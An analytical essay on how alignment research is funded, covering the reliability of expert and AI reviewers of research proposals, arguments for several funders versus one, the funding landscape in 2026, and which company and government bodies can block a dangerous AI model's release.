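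The 23 percent and 50 percent figures describe the same result. The first is lower because it covers all papers, most of which both committees rejected. Together, the figures imply that each committee accepted about 23 percent of the papers. If the committees had chosen papers at random at that rate, each would have rejected 77 percent of the papers the other accepted. The actual figure of 50 percent is clearly better, but the outcome for a paper near the borderline still depended heavily on which committee read it.

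Beygelzimer and colleagues conclude that a more selective conference would be more arbitrary. This matters for grants because funders often accept a smaller share than NeurIPS does. In both years, the two committees' average scores correlated at 0.55 to 0.59. Suppose a funder's scores were equally consistent, with errors that follow a bell curve, and it accepted 7.5 percent of applicants, about the share that UK AISI funded in its first round. A second panel would then reject about two thirds of the applicants the first panel chose.

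More reviewers per panel would make the results more repeatable. Arbuzov puts the reliability of a single reviewer at 0.34, a pooled estimate from research on peer review. If reviewers' errors are independent, the scores of two panels of three or four reviewers should correlate at 0.61 to 0.67. That is a little above what NeurIPS measured and close to the 0.60 to 0.66 from a repeat review at the US National Science Foundation. To reach 0.9, each panel would need about 18 reviewers.

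### Why disagreement doesn't reveal pass rates

When two committees disagree about a paper, one of them is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. The 2021 results are consistent with very different kinds of committee. In both columns below, as in 2021, each committee accepts about 23 percent of papers and the two disagree on 23 percent. The calculation assumes the committees have the same pass rates and make independent errors.

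| | If 10% of papers are good | If 40% of papers are good |
|---|---|---|
| Good papers each committee accepts | 97% | 53% |
| Bad papers each committee accepts | 15% | 3% |
| Disagreements that concern a good paper | 3% | 87% |
| Accepting on one approval beats requiring two if a good paper gains more than | 34 times what a bad one loses | 0.15 times what a bad one loses |

The committees in the left column almost never miss a good paper, so a second chance mostly lets in bad ones. Those in the right column miss nearly half the good papers, so a second chance mostly lets in good ones. The experiment's results are consistent with both cases, which lead to opposite advice about whether to add reviewers in parallel or in series.

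Committees that share a bias also agree, so agreement doesn't prove good judgment either. Beygelzimer and colleagues take the results as a sign of how hard it is to measure research quality objectively, and suggest that authors shouldn't be too discouraged by a rejection.

Conference reviewers also have an easier job than foundation reviewers, because they read finished papers. Foundation reviewers read proposals and have to guess what the research will find.

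### When safety researchers rate proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) is a benchmark that tests whether AI models can predict the preferences of AI safety researchers. Its data also show how far the researchers agreed with one another. Ten reviewers, recruited from a fellowship program and an independent research center, rated 135 short proposals for empirical safety projects. They had between six months and four years of experience. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals in answer to 45 questions, which the model and Baig and colleagues had mostly derived from proposals by human researchers.

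Four researchers compared three proposals for each question. They scored each proposal from 1, typical of a language model, to 5, worthy of a full-time alignment researcher, and said how confident they were. Then they discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two researchers in the other pair, so persuasion between discussion partners can't explain any agreement they found.

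Before discussion, researchers agreed on the better of two proposals 53 percent of the time, barely more than the 50 percent expected by chance. After discussion, agreement across all levels of confidence was 49 percent. But among judgments made with strong confidence, agreement rose from 59 percent before discussion to 68 percent after. Averaging the two discussion partners' original scores gave 57 percent, so the conversation seems to have added something, although each of these figures for strong confidence rests on fewer than 80 comparisons.

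The final benchmark contains 92 pairs from 50 proposals. In each pair, one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals and scored them at least two points apart. Other researchers' scores favored the same proposal an estimated 77 percent of the time. Baig and colleagues had dropped some pairs to stop a few proposals from dominating, and other ways of choosing which pairs to drop gave estimates of 70 to 82 percent. One researcher supplied the labels for 38 of the 92 pairs.

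We can roughly estimate experts' accuracy from how often they agree. If two equally skilled experts each pick the better proposal with probability c, and their errors are independent, they agree with probability c² + (1 − c)². The last column of the next table gives the pass rates of a reviewer with the same accuracy, assuming errors follow a bell curve and the reviewer is equally prone to false approvals and false rejections.

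| Judgments | Agreement | Accuracy of each expert | Approval of good and bad proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% | 62% | 59% and 41% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion | 68% | 80% | 72% and 28% |
| Pairs in the benchmark | 77% | 87% | 79% and 21% |

The pass rates in the bottom row are close to the 80 and 20 percent used in the earlier examples, but that row covers only the clearest cases. The top row is closer to what a funder would get by asking for quick opinions on everything. With the top row's pass rates, one reviewer in the earlier research example yields 1.39 per proposal and two in parallel yield 1.90, while funding everything yields 2.10. If a funder has enough money for every proposal, reviewers this weak reject too much good work to be useful unless they lower their bar.

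Most funders don't have enough money for that, and could draw lots instead. In the same example, a randomly chosen grant is worth 2.1 on average, one that the weak reviewer approves is worth 3.2, and one that the 80-and-20 reviewer approves is worth 8.5. So even poor reviewing beats a lottery among all applicants, if it is cheap. A lottery makes more sense among the remaining proposals that reviewers can't tell apart.

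The conversion probably makes the experts look worse than they are in some ways and better in others. Opus 4.6 wrote all the proposals and had already filtered out its worst, so many pairs may have contained two proposals of nearly equal merit. Experts could disagree about those and still be good at telling excellent work from poor work. But any taste the experts share raises their agreement without making them more accurate.

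The reviewers also worked fast. A commenter on the online announcement of *TASTE* calculated that they had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and doubted that this was enough to form a considered opinion. Two side experiments support this doubt. When Baig and colleagues asked reviewers to choose between paraphrased human proposals and AI-written ones, without discussion or confidence ratings, each kind won about half the time and the reviewers agreed with one another only about half the time. In December 2025 the team also entered two AI-written proposals, the best of 40, in a real selection meeting for Anthropic's fellowship program. Nobody noticed that a model had written them, and they ranked 37th and last out of 74.

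### What the experts disagreed about

Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and had an AI model sort 129 disagreements by their main cause. In 17 percent, one researcher had misread the proposal. In another 9 percent, one didn't know about relevant earlier work, and in 6 percent both found the text confusing. More time, clearer writing or a literature search might settle such disagreements.

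Other disagreements would remain after a careful reading. The largest group, 23 percent, came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalize or how future AI systems would behave. In 21 percent, the researchers gave different weights to importance, novelty and the chance of success. One researcher defended a proposal as a simple and necessary first step, while her partner disliked it because it was an obvious thing to try. Both kept their preferences after discussing it. Disputes like this one are partly about what a grant is for, whereas Sah and Stiglitz assume that reviewers want the same thing and differ only in judgment.

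These researchers tended to prefer novel, riskier proposals, whereas critics often accuse grant panels of playing safe. Baig and colleagues asked five AI models which proposal in each pair was more novel and which was more likely to succeed. The researchers' choices correlated positively with the models' judgments of novelty (0.36 to 0.51) and negatively with their judgments of the chance of success (−0.29 to −0.42). But the researchers had been told to mark down ideas that merely repeated published work and not to worry much about whether a project would fit into the available time. They also had no money to lose. The same people might score more cautiously for a foundation that has to defend its failures to donors.

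### Can AI models do the reviewing?

Baig and colleagues tested 19 AI models on the 92 pairs. The best, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the experts' labels 60 percent of the time, and the others ranged from 41 to 59 percent. On so few pairs, coin tosses would usually score between 40 and 60 percent, so only Fable 5 did better than chance, and only narrowly. The pairs also aren't fully independent, because some proposals appear in up to ten of them.

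The models made some errors that people rarely make. Reversing the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by as much as 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question it was written for, although their instructions told them not to. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, five leading models improved by an average of 17 points on pairs of proposals written for the same question, though there were only 18 such pairs. The wording of the task also mattered, as Claude Opus 5 scored 51 percent when asked to predict the researchers' preferences and 62 percent when asked for its own.

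AI models do much better once someone has chosen the problem and the results can be measured. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models and 24 human experts eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model or expert designed experiments, a separate AI agent ran them, and the score depended on how much computing power was needed to reach a given result. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempt on each task (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

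One explanation for the contrast is that models are good at solving research problems but poor at judging which ones deserve to be solved. Another is that the *TASTE* labels are unreliable. A model may fail to match them because it has bad judgment or because its preferences differ from those of the one researcher who supplied 41 percent of them. Low scores on this benchmark are therefore weak evidence that AI models would choose worse research than people do. They better support the narrower conclusion that nobody has yet shown that the models would choose well.

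A funder with too many applications might still want a model to discard the weakest before anyone reads them. Proposals would then have to pass both the model and the human reviewer. If the labels were correct and the model's errors followed a bell curve, 60 percent accuracy would mean passing 57 percent of good proposals and 43 percent of bad ones. Adding this filter before the usual 80-and-20 reviewer in the research example lowers the value per proposal from 2.22 to 1.29. It also reduces the human's reading by 56 percent, but that makes up for the loss only if reading one proposal costs more than 1.7 times what a bad grant wastes.

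The lost proposals might not be a random sample, either. The models' preferences were nearly uncorrelated with their own novelty ratings, whereas the researchers clearly favored proposals the models rated as novel. If such a model did the first sorting, it would remove many ideas that experts would have liked for their originality. It would be safer to have a model search for earlier work or point out where a reviewer has misread a proposal, since such mistakes caused about a quarter of the experts' disagreements and a person can check this kind of help quickly.

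### Scores, rankings and champions

Funders who can afford only some proposals also have to decide how to combine several imperfect opinions. *Organizational Selection of Innovation* (Böttcher and Klingebiel, 2024) simulates this choice. In the model, reviewers estimate a project's quality less accurately the further its field is from their expertise. The organization gives a fixed number of grants to the highest-ranked projects.

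Relying on one generalist was almost always worse than combining several opinions. Majority voting did poorly when there were few grants for many projects, because a yes-or-no vote doesn't record how much a reviewer likes a project, so many projects end up tied. Averaging scores worked better. Ranking, in which each reviewer lists the projects in order and the organization adds up the positions, often worked better still. It limits the damage when one reviewer badly misjudges a project in an unfamiliar field.

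In a simulation, delegation beat ranking only when the organization had the right experts and knew which projects to give them. Regranting similarly works best if the people with budgets mostly fund what they understand. The simulation assumed that reviewers are honest and don't confer, and that projects don't affect one another. Its results are therefore a reason to try rankings, but they don't prove that rankings would help a real foundation.

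Böttcher and Klingebiel's rules all treat false approvals and false rejections equally. A funder that is more worried about missing something great can let a minority of reviewers, or even a single strong supporter, approve a proposal. They mention that some venture capitalists deliberately use minority voting because a few investments bring in most of the returns, and missing one of those is the costliest mistake.

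The k-of-n formula gives a rough idea of when a minority of reviewers should be able to approve a grant. Suppose again that one proposal in ten is good, and that five independent reviewers each pass 80 percent of good proposals and 20 percent of bad ones. Requiring three approvals is best as long as a good grant gains less than 36 times what a bad one loses. Above that, requiring two is better, and a single champion should be enough only above 576 times. The research example used a gain of 30, which is close to the point where two approvals become the better rule. If the best alignment projects are hundreds of times as valuable as the cost of a failed grant, a funder should let two reviewers in favour overrule three against, but one may still be too few. A funder could make champions more selective by giving each reviewer only one or two votes a year that can approve a proposal alone.

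### Why the pass rates remain unknown

It is hard to estimate how often reviewers reject good alignment proposals, because most rejected projects are never carried out. A funder could find out by supporting a random sample of the proposals it rejected and comparing their results with those of its normal grants. The sample needs to be random because a funder that chooses among rejected proposals, as may happen in a decentralized system, will pick those it finds promising, and their successes are little evidence of how the rest would have done.

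The rate of false approvals is hard to measure, even though funded projects produce results. Much alignment research concerns AI systems that don't exist yet, and a finding may prove useful or worthless only when they do. Expert labels can't replace that evidence, because they record what informed people expect now. If a whole field is wrong about which dangers matter, its experts will agree on labels that are wrong.

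Other measures are narrower. *TastyBench* judged research by how quickly papers collected citations, a measure its creators came to suspect was flawed. Chen, Wen and Kirchner took a more direct approach by having AI agents develop training methods against ten alignment failures, such as deception and sycophancy, that public benchmarks can already detect. For this kind of work, a funder could compare its reviewers' predictions with the results within months to estimate real pass rates. Those rates might not apply to research on dangers that no benchmark captures yet, where reviewers have less evidence.

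The other inputs to the model are no better known. The share of alignment proposals that are good depends on what a funder counts as good, and the gain from a good one depends on how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe and how much one project can reduce that risk. People who agree on a proposal's scientific quality can still differ by a factor of a hundred in their estimates of that gain.

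## Would more independent funders produce a better alignment portfolio?

The research examples so far gave each grant a fixed value, whatever else the funder supported. That assumption fits consumer products, where each successful launch adds its own profit, better than it fits alignment research. If one method of keeping advanced AI under control works well enough, a second working method adds much less. A funder therefore has to judge its grants together, as an investor judges a portfolio.

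Suppose that one success is enough, and that approach i succeeds with probability q_i. If the approaches succeed or fail independently, the value of the portfolio is the probability that at least one works:

```
P(at least one succeeds) = 1 − (1 − q1) × (1 − q2) × ... × (1 − qn) = 1 − ∏(1 − q_i)
```

If five independent approaches each have a 10 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 41 percent. If all five depend on the same assumption, so that they either all succeed or all fail, the chance is 10 percent, the same as for one approach alone. If their outcomes are linked in this way in 30 percent of cases and independent in the rest, the chance is 32 percent.

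The average number of successes is 0.5 in all three cases. Diversity helps here only because a second success adds nothing. If every success were equally valuable, diversity would make no difference on average. If safety required all five approaches to work, because each covered a gap the others left, it would be better for them to succeed or fail together. All five would then succeed 10 percent of the time, compared with once in 100,000 if they were independent. The case for a diverse portfolio thus depends on seeing alignment projects mainly as alternatives to one another.

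### The trouble with ranking proposals one at a time

Funders often score each proposal separately. According to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the Alignment Project assessed every application for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and team ability. None of these criteria measures overlap between proposals, though a moderation board later reviewed the full proposals and could have corrected for it.

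Suppose a funder has five proposals and can afford to fund three. Three of the proposals rely on the same assumption about how neural networks learn, which has a 25 percent chance of being true. Each of these projects has an 80 percent chance of success if the assumption is true and fails if it is false, so each has a 20 percent chance overall. The other two proposals are unrelated and have chances of 15 and 12 percent. A funder who ranks proposals individually picks the first three and has a 25 percent chance of at least one success. Funding only one of those three, plus the two lower-ranked proposals, raises that chance to 40 percent.

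An unrelated project adds its own chance of success multiplied by the chance that everything else fails. After the first grant, the 15 percent proposal therefore adds 12 percentage points, while a second project from the top group adds only 4.

Adding funders doesn't automatically solve this problem. Three funders with one grant each would end up with the same 25 percent if they ranked the proposals alike. If each were equally likely to favor any of the three approaches, they would average 31 percent, because they would sometimes cover all three approaches and sometimes all fund the same one. That is better than a single funder who ranks proposals individually, but worse than one who chooses them as a set. The three funders could match the funder who chooses a set by comparing plans before awarding grants.

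### Dividing up research effort

The philosopher Philip Kitcher studied a similar problem in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), which asked how a scientific community should divide itself among rival methods. For example, ten teams looking for the same answer might have a 50 percent chance of finding it if they all use the favored method, and a 48 percent chance if only eight do, because the last two add little. If those two together have a 15 percent chance with a rival method, splitting up raises the community's chance to 56 percent. But if each team picks the more promising method, they will all pick the same one.

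Kitcher argued that ambition could help spread scientists across methods. If the first team to succeed gets all the credit, each of the ten teams on the favored method has a 5 percent chance of getting it. One of them would do better to switch to the rival method, where it would have a 10 percent chance working alone. Foundations that wanted credit for a breakthrough others had missed might spread out for the same reason. However, the scientists in Kitcher's model know roughly how promising each method is and how many others are using it, and they don't have to persuade anyone to fund them.

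Kevin Zollman's *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010) models scientists learning which of two methods is better. Each scientist tries the method that currently looks better, then learns from their own results and those of the colleagues they are in touch with. If everyone hears every result, early bad luck can lead the whole community to drop the better method, and then nobody gathers the evidence that would correct the mistake. Communities with fewer connections learn more slowly but get the right answer more often.

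Zollman's historical example is stomach ulcers. A study published in 1954 found no bacteria in stomach samples from more than 1,000 patients, and most researchers gave up the idea that bacteria caused ulcers. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall revived the idea in the 1980s and were right. In the simulations, stubborn scientists protect a community from this kind of mistake just as well as sparse communication does. A community with both does badly because it can't settle on the better method even after the evidence has been gathered.

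Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor replied in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017) that limiting communication helps only when the problem is hard, meaning that there are few scientists, little data and methods that are nearly equally good. For easier problems, more communication is better. Alignment may well be a hard problem in this sense, since the field is small and reviewers have little evidence about which approaches will work.

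Shahar Avin added a central funder to this kind of model in *Centralized Funding and Epistemic Exploration* (2019). Each research approach is a point on a landscape, and the point's height represents how significant the results would be. The funder decides which researchers can explore, and discoveries change the landscape for everyone else. Avin found that on large landscapes, funding that included some random allocation did much better than peer review. Peer reviewers favor the approaches that already look best, so large areas go unexplored.

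The earlier comparison, in which even weak reviewing beat a lottery, assumed that each grant's value was independent of the others, so it left out the benefit of exploration in Avin's lottery. A single foundation can also run a lottery, so his result is a reason not to always pick what looks best, rather than a reason to avoid having a single funder. However, Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015) showed in *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor* that deliberately looking for new approaches is not always the best strategy, and they found errors in an influential earlier model that had favored it.

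### When every grant displaces another

Sah and Stiglitz's model places no limit on how many projects can be approved, so the only harm from a polyarchy's extra approvals is the losses from bad projects. When a funder has a fixed budget, each bad grant also keeps a good project from being funded.

In the earlier pool of 1,000 proposals, 100 are good, and each reviewer approves 80% of good proposals and 20% of bad ones. Without a budget limit, two funders in parallel support 96 good proposals, and one funder whose two reviewers must agree supports 64. If there is money for only 75 grants in total, and funders choose at random among the proposals they have approved, the single funder makes 48 good grants. Two funders with half the money and one reviewer each make about 22, roughly what one funder with one reviewer would make. They can't afford most of what they approve, so giving proposals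 a second chance of approval adds little.

The single funder runs out of proposals that both reviewers like after 100 grants. With the earlier values for good and bad grants, the two separate funders overtake it once they can afford about 260 grants between them.

Alignment funding in 2026 may be closer to the second situation. Coefficient Giving says that its impact is limited mainly by staff time. If reviewers can read only a limited number of proposals and funders don't support unread ones, a second reading of one proposal takes the place of a first reading of another. In the same example, 1,000 readings are worth 2,220 if each covers a different proposal, but only about 1,500 if two reviewers read each proposal, whether in series or in parallel. When reviewers are scarce, a new funder therefore helps most by reviewing work that nobody else has assessed.

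### Who funds alignment research in late 2026

In 2017 donors gave around $9 million to AI safety, according to *Grantmaking for AI safety* by 80,000 Hours, a careers charity whose main funder is Coefficient Giving. The table shows the larger philanthropic funders now. Most of the amounts are rough estimates, and they include AI safety work other than alignment research.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | How it chooses |
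|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million | over $1 billion | A staff member investigates and usually one other person signs off |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | Advises large donors and runs its own funds |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million | A small team, which also covers biosecurity and cybersecurity |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $20–40 million | Several recommenders, whom donors follow as far as they like |
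| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million | Staff, with an interest in misuse and in cooperation between AI systems |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | Calls for academic research |
| Manifund | $6 million | $6 million | Regrantors and individual donors |

On these figures, Coefficient Giving provided about 70 percent of the total in 2025 and will provide a little under 60 percent in 2026. Economists often express concentration as the number of equal-sized funders that would produce the same level of concentration, which is 1.9 for 2025 and 2.6 for 2026. Coefficient Giving nearly tripled its giving, but the field still became less concentrated, mainly because Longview grew faster and the OpenAI Foundation started making grants.

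Coefficient Giving finds many of its grants through its own research, but it also publishes calls for proposals. Its *TAIS RFP* (2025), a call for technical safety research, listed 21 areas, marking some as favorites and warning that others would face a high bar. To move faster, the funder has since shortened its investigations and removed approval steps. It approved $10 million for a mathematics institute led by Fields Medalist Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after the first conversation.

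The Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor is Jaan Tallinn, uses several recommenders who each assess the applications. They discuss and revise their evaluations until the last meeting, and each donor decides how much to defer to each recommender. A recommender who strongly favors an unusual project can get it funded without convincing the others, as long as a donor trusts that recommender.

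*Lightcone Commons* (Habryka, 2026) describes a platform that opens this method to more donors. Donors and evaluators each rank the projects they would fund and state the point at which more money for one project would be better spent on the next. If two donors want the same project, they split its cost in proportion to their budgets. A donor giving $10 million and one giving $5 million would pay $100,000 and $50,000 for a $150,000 project. No participant can veto another's grant, so the platform is a polyarchy in which donors share costs. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants to individuals and new projects, put about $2 million into a first round of roughly $20 million. Lightcone Commons has since decided that round's grants.

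The platform's rankings allow for diminishing returns within a project but not for overlap between projects. If an evaluator funds one project, nothing automatically lowers the rank of a close copy. Participants can correct for this themselves, because they can see one another's plans and revise their own before the round closes.

Governments also fund alignment research. The UK's Alignment Project drew applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries and awarded 60 grants in fields including economics, learning theory and cognitive science. One grant supports economists at Yale and MIT who are designing rules and incentives for AI systems. Another supports physicists at Stanford who want to make the outcome of training easier to predict. This is some evidence that a single program can attract varied ideas if it advertises widely. But according to AISI's *The Alignment Project*, applications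 are closed and a similar program in 2026 is unlikely, so it is not a steady second source of funding.

AI companies also pay for some of this work. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services are partners in the Alignment Project. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for its own product, Tinker, to researchers studying the safety of models with published weights. The credits can support experiments that need Tinker, but not salaries or work that needs no computing.

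### Two large funders or one twice as big?

Donors who are getting rich from AI companies could give to Coefficient Giving or help build a second funder of the same size. If total funding is the same, having two funders mainly changes who decides what to fund and what happens when one fails.

The first argument for having two funders is that organizations would depend less on one. Many could not replace a grant from Coefficient Giving. A single program officer's uncertain judgment can then decide whether an organization survives, so its leaders have reason to plan around that person's preferences. Some organizations already have several funders. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the research group's supporters. An organization like this could survive losing a small funder,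 but it might still have to close if it lost one that provided most of its budget.

The second argument is that few people will work on whatever a dominant funder's staff undervalue. A researcher in one of the areas where Coefficient Giving set a high bar would benefit considerably from a funder with different priorities. A process designed for $100 million grants is also poorly suited to a $100,000 pilot study. Coefficient Giving expects to keep turning down many proposals, "even good ones", to concentrate on its most important bets. Smaller funders can fund some of the proposals it rejects.

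The third argument is that a single funder is a single point of failure. *Issues with centralised grantmaking*, a 2022 forum post, raised the concern that a dozen people were responsible for hundreds of millions of dollars. It praised a new regranting program at the FTX Future Fund as the sort of experiment that would reduce blind spots. The regrantors brought new judgment to the choice of grants, but all of their money came from one fortune, and the fund collapsed when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt that November.

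Several new funders could repeat that mistake on a larger scale. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, linked the next wave of money to the stock-market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic has since gone public. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate that Anthropic's staff and the OpenAI Foundation could together give $37–100 billion a year to all causes once both companies are listed. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, Coefficient Giving's main donor, also have much of their wealth tied to AI.

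If all the large funders depend on the value of AI companies, one crash could wipe out most of their money. The damage might be smaller than it looks because, as one of Chen's commenters pointed out, safety funding would be worth much less if AI had slowed down. This argument is weaker if share prices fall for reasons unrelated to technical progress.

### The case for concentration

Good grantmakers are scarce. *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (Hazell, 2026) estimates that only 30 to 60 people in the world do this work for AI safety. If a second large funder hired its staff from the first, it would add no reviewing capacity, and everyone would lose time to recruitment and new procedures. The new funder's early decisions would probably also be worse. Doubling Coefficient Giving's budget would avoid these problems if its staff could handle the extra money.

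Advocates of new funders reply that no foundation can grow that fast. Coefficient Giving is evidence against this, since it doubled its AI safety commitments in 2025 and is on course to nearly triple them in 2026. But it did so partly by checking each grant less, and nobody knows yet how that has affected the grants' quality.

Private information also favors having a small number of funders. A proposal shows little about whether an applicant treats colleagues badly or has abandoned earlier projects. Grantmakers learn this from confidential conversations, and a commenter on the 2022 post argued that three to five close colleagues can share it far more easily than 100 people can. A new funder without this information may not know why others said no, a problem 80,000 Hours calls adverse selection. In the research example, one in ten of all proposals is good, but only one in 37 of those the first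 reviewer rejected is good.

Separate funders also duplicate work. Applicants write several proposals, several people check the same references, and two funders may unknowingly pay for the same thing. Shared applications and joint funding reduce this waste. They can also reduce independence if evaluators read one another's opinions before forming their own. Zollman's simulations suggest a compromise in which funders share facts and budgets early but withhold their verdicts until each has decided.

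The most serious objection is that more funders give a harmful project more chances to find support, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. Going from one large funder to two adds far less risk than going to 20. The money would support perhaps a dozen funders like Coefficient Giving, and the risk would still be substantial unless they warned one another.

Some advocates of more funders argue that a lone funder is more dangerous than several because no peer can talk it out of a mistake. In the model of the unilateralist's curse, this is true only if the funders discuss risky grants and take each other's views seriously, and funders who act separately do worse than a single funder.

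### Does a new funder bring new judgment?

If a second funder tends to make the same mistakes as the first, it will fund few of the good proposals that the first wrongly rejected. A second funder that always agreed with the first would add no new judgment, though it would still protect applicants if the first went bankrupt or was caught up in a scandal.

The 2022 post predicted a lot of overlap between funders' decisions. Grantmakers lack full information, so they ask whether someone in their network can vouch for an applicant, whether the applicant's background is impressive, and whether they share the applicant's theory of how the work will help. These questions are sensible, but funders with the same network will overlook the same applicants. Hiring different people might therefore help more than creating another organization. A commenter suggested recruiting grantmakers from other countries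 and academic backgrounds while keeping the total number the same, to reduce blind spots without worsening the unilateralist's curse.

There is a limit to how much funders' judgments can differ. Another commenter guessed that a specialty such as interpretability might have only about 50 real experts, so two funders with different staff may still consult the same few people.

Lightcone Commons shows that a funder can get its money and its judgment from different people. Donors had tentatively offered about $24 million for the first round, including $15 million from Tallinn and Moskovitz, who already finance other funders in the table. The evaluators are less familiar as grantmakers. They include Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early alignment organization, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. Another evaluator, Caleb Parikh, runs two of the funds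 that contributed money. So the platform probably adds more new judgment than new money, though most of its evaluators are well-known figures in the same small field.

Comparing how funders rate the same proposals could show how much their judgments differ. Lightcone Commons imports applications from the Long-Term Future Fund and Manifund, so its evaluators see some of the same proposals as those funders. If the evaluators and those funders independently chose mostly the same projects, a new funder of this kind would add little diversity. Disagreement would be harder to interpret, as it was at NeurIPS.

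### Separate budgets inside one funder

A single foundation could try to get the same diversity by giving several teams their own budgets. Coefficient Giving has moved a little in this direction. Most of its AI teams are organized by theme and plan for a range of dates by which AI might transform the world, while a team that Claire Zabel launched in 2025 plans for that happening within a few years. Because the teams plan for different timelines, a mistake about timing is less likely to ruin the whole portfolio.

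One owner can also coordinate more easily than separate foundations. It can stop two teams from paying for the same project, share confidential information among them, and reserve some money for approaches no team has covered. In the three-grant example, this coordination could raise the chance of success from 31 percent to 40 percent.

The teams will stay independent only if the foundation's leaders promise to let them make grants the leaders dislike. Sah and Stiglitz doubted that owners could keep such a promise. Staff may also censor themselves if one director decides promotions for all the teams. A foundation could make the promise more credible by choosing team leaders who openly disagree, fixing their budgets for several years, and blocking grants only for legal reasons or because a project might be dangerous.

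A donor can go further and hand money to people outside the foundation, as Moskovitz has done on a small scale. His $5 million for the first round of Lightcone Commons is about half a percent of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety in 2026, and he plans to give $10 million over the first year if the round goes well. Evaluators who don't work for Coefficient Giving recommend how to spend the money, but donors on the platform keep full control of their money and can leave at any time.

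Separate budgets for teams within a foundation can correct for blind spots, but they do much less to protect grantees who depend on that foundation. A scandal, a fall in the donor's wealth, or a change of mind by the donor would affect every team at once. To guard against these risks, the field needs donors whose money comes from other sources, preferably not AI companies.

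## Who can stop a dangerous AI release?

A researcher usually has to drop a project if every funder rejects it, but a company that has trained a frontier model can release it unless someone stops it. As of late 2026, no US federal law requires the company to get approval first. Whether a dangerous model reaches the public therefore depends on who examines it and which of them can block the release rather than only advise against it.

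### Inside the company

The company's own staff review a model first, under a published safety framework. Companies revise these frameworks often, so some roles in the 2025 versions may have changed.

Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of May 2025, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decided whether a model with dangerous abilities had good enough safeguards. Before going ahead, they had to share their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints directors. The policy didn't require either body's approval, although a board can normally overrule its chief executive.

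OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 set up a Safety Advisory Group of employees to recommend safeguards. Company leaders could accept or reject its advice, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversaw them. OpenAI announced in 2024 that this committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns, which makes it the clearest veto point among the three companies.

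Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework covered models that had reached certain levels of dangerous ability. The company could make such a model generally available only after an internal governance body accepted the safety case, a written argument that the risks were acceptable. The framework did not specify which of several internal councils would decide.

An advisory group protects the public less than a group with a veto. Suppose an advisory group recognizes 80 percent of dangerous models, and leaders who wouldn't have noticed the danger themselves follow its advice 90 percent of the time. Then 28 percent of dangerous models are released, compared with 20 percent if the group had a veto. The larger problem may be that everyone involved works for, or helps govern, a company that earns money from the release.

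### What governments can already do

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. Developers don't need the European Commission's approval before a release, but the Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine a company that fails to comply. The Commission can therefore block a model, but will usually do so after the model is in use.

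The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the frontier model laws passed by California, New York and Illinois with a federal draft from June 2026. The draft would require developers to publish a report on a new model's uses, restrictions and risk assessments before or at release, and the state laws have largely similar requirements. These reports help outsiders judge a model, but if a company publishes its report on release day, outsiders have no time to object before the model is released.

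Government testing in the United States is voluntary. In June 2026 President Donald Trump signed an executive order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A company that skips such a review, or disregards its findings, can still release its model.

The federal government has nevertheless stopped a model, using a power that Congress created for other purposes. In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic then blocked access for all users. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complained that the administration had given no public explanation. LawAI, which studies the law of AI, described the move as a de facto licensing regime. It called for legislation but took no position on whether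 the controls were wise, which depended on how serious a vulnerability in the model was.

So one department could remove a model from public use without first persuading an evaluator or a judge. This was possible because Anthropic controlled the servers that ran the model. The same order would have had much less effect on a model whose weights people had already downloaded.

### The White House accord

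On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of several technology companies signed an accord on AI safety. According to the Associated Press (*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026), the signatories included Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, OpenAI's Greg Brockman, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Elon Musk, whose company xAI is now part of SpaceX.

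Each company promised "robust internal controls" and an independent external auditor to check whether they work. A committee of each company's board would evaluate the internal and external auditors' reports. Trump also spoke of naming about ten people to watch over the effort and one person to oversee the agreement.

None of these bodies is reported to have the power to block a release. The auditor assesses the company's controls but does not approve individual models, and the board committee evaluates the auditor's report. The committee might persuade the full board to hold a model back, but boards could already do that. If the auditors are independent and thorough, the accord may affect releases mainly by giving directors better information.

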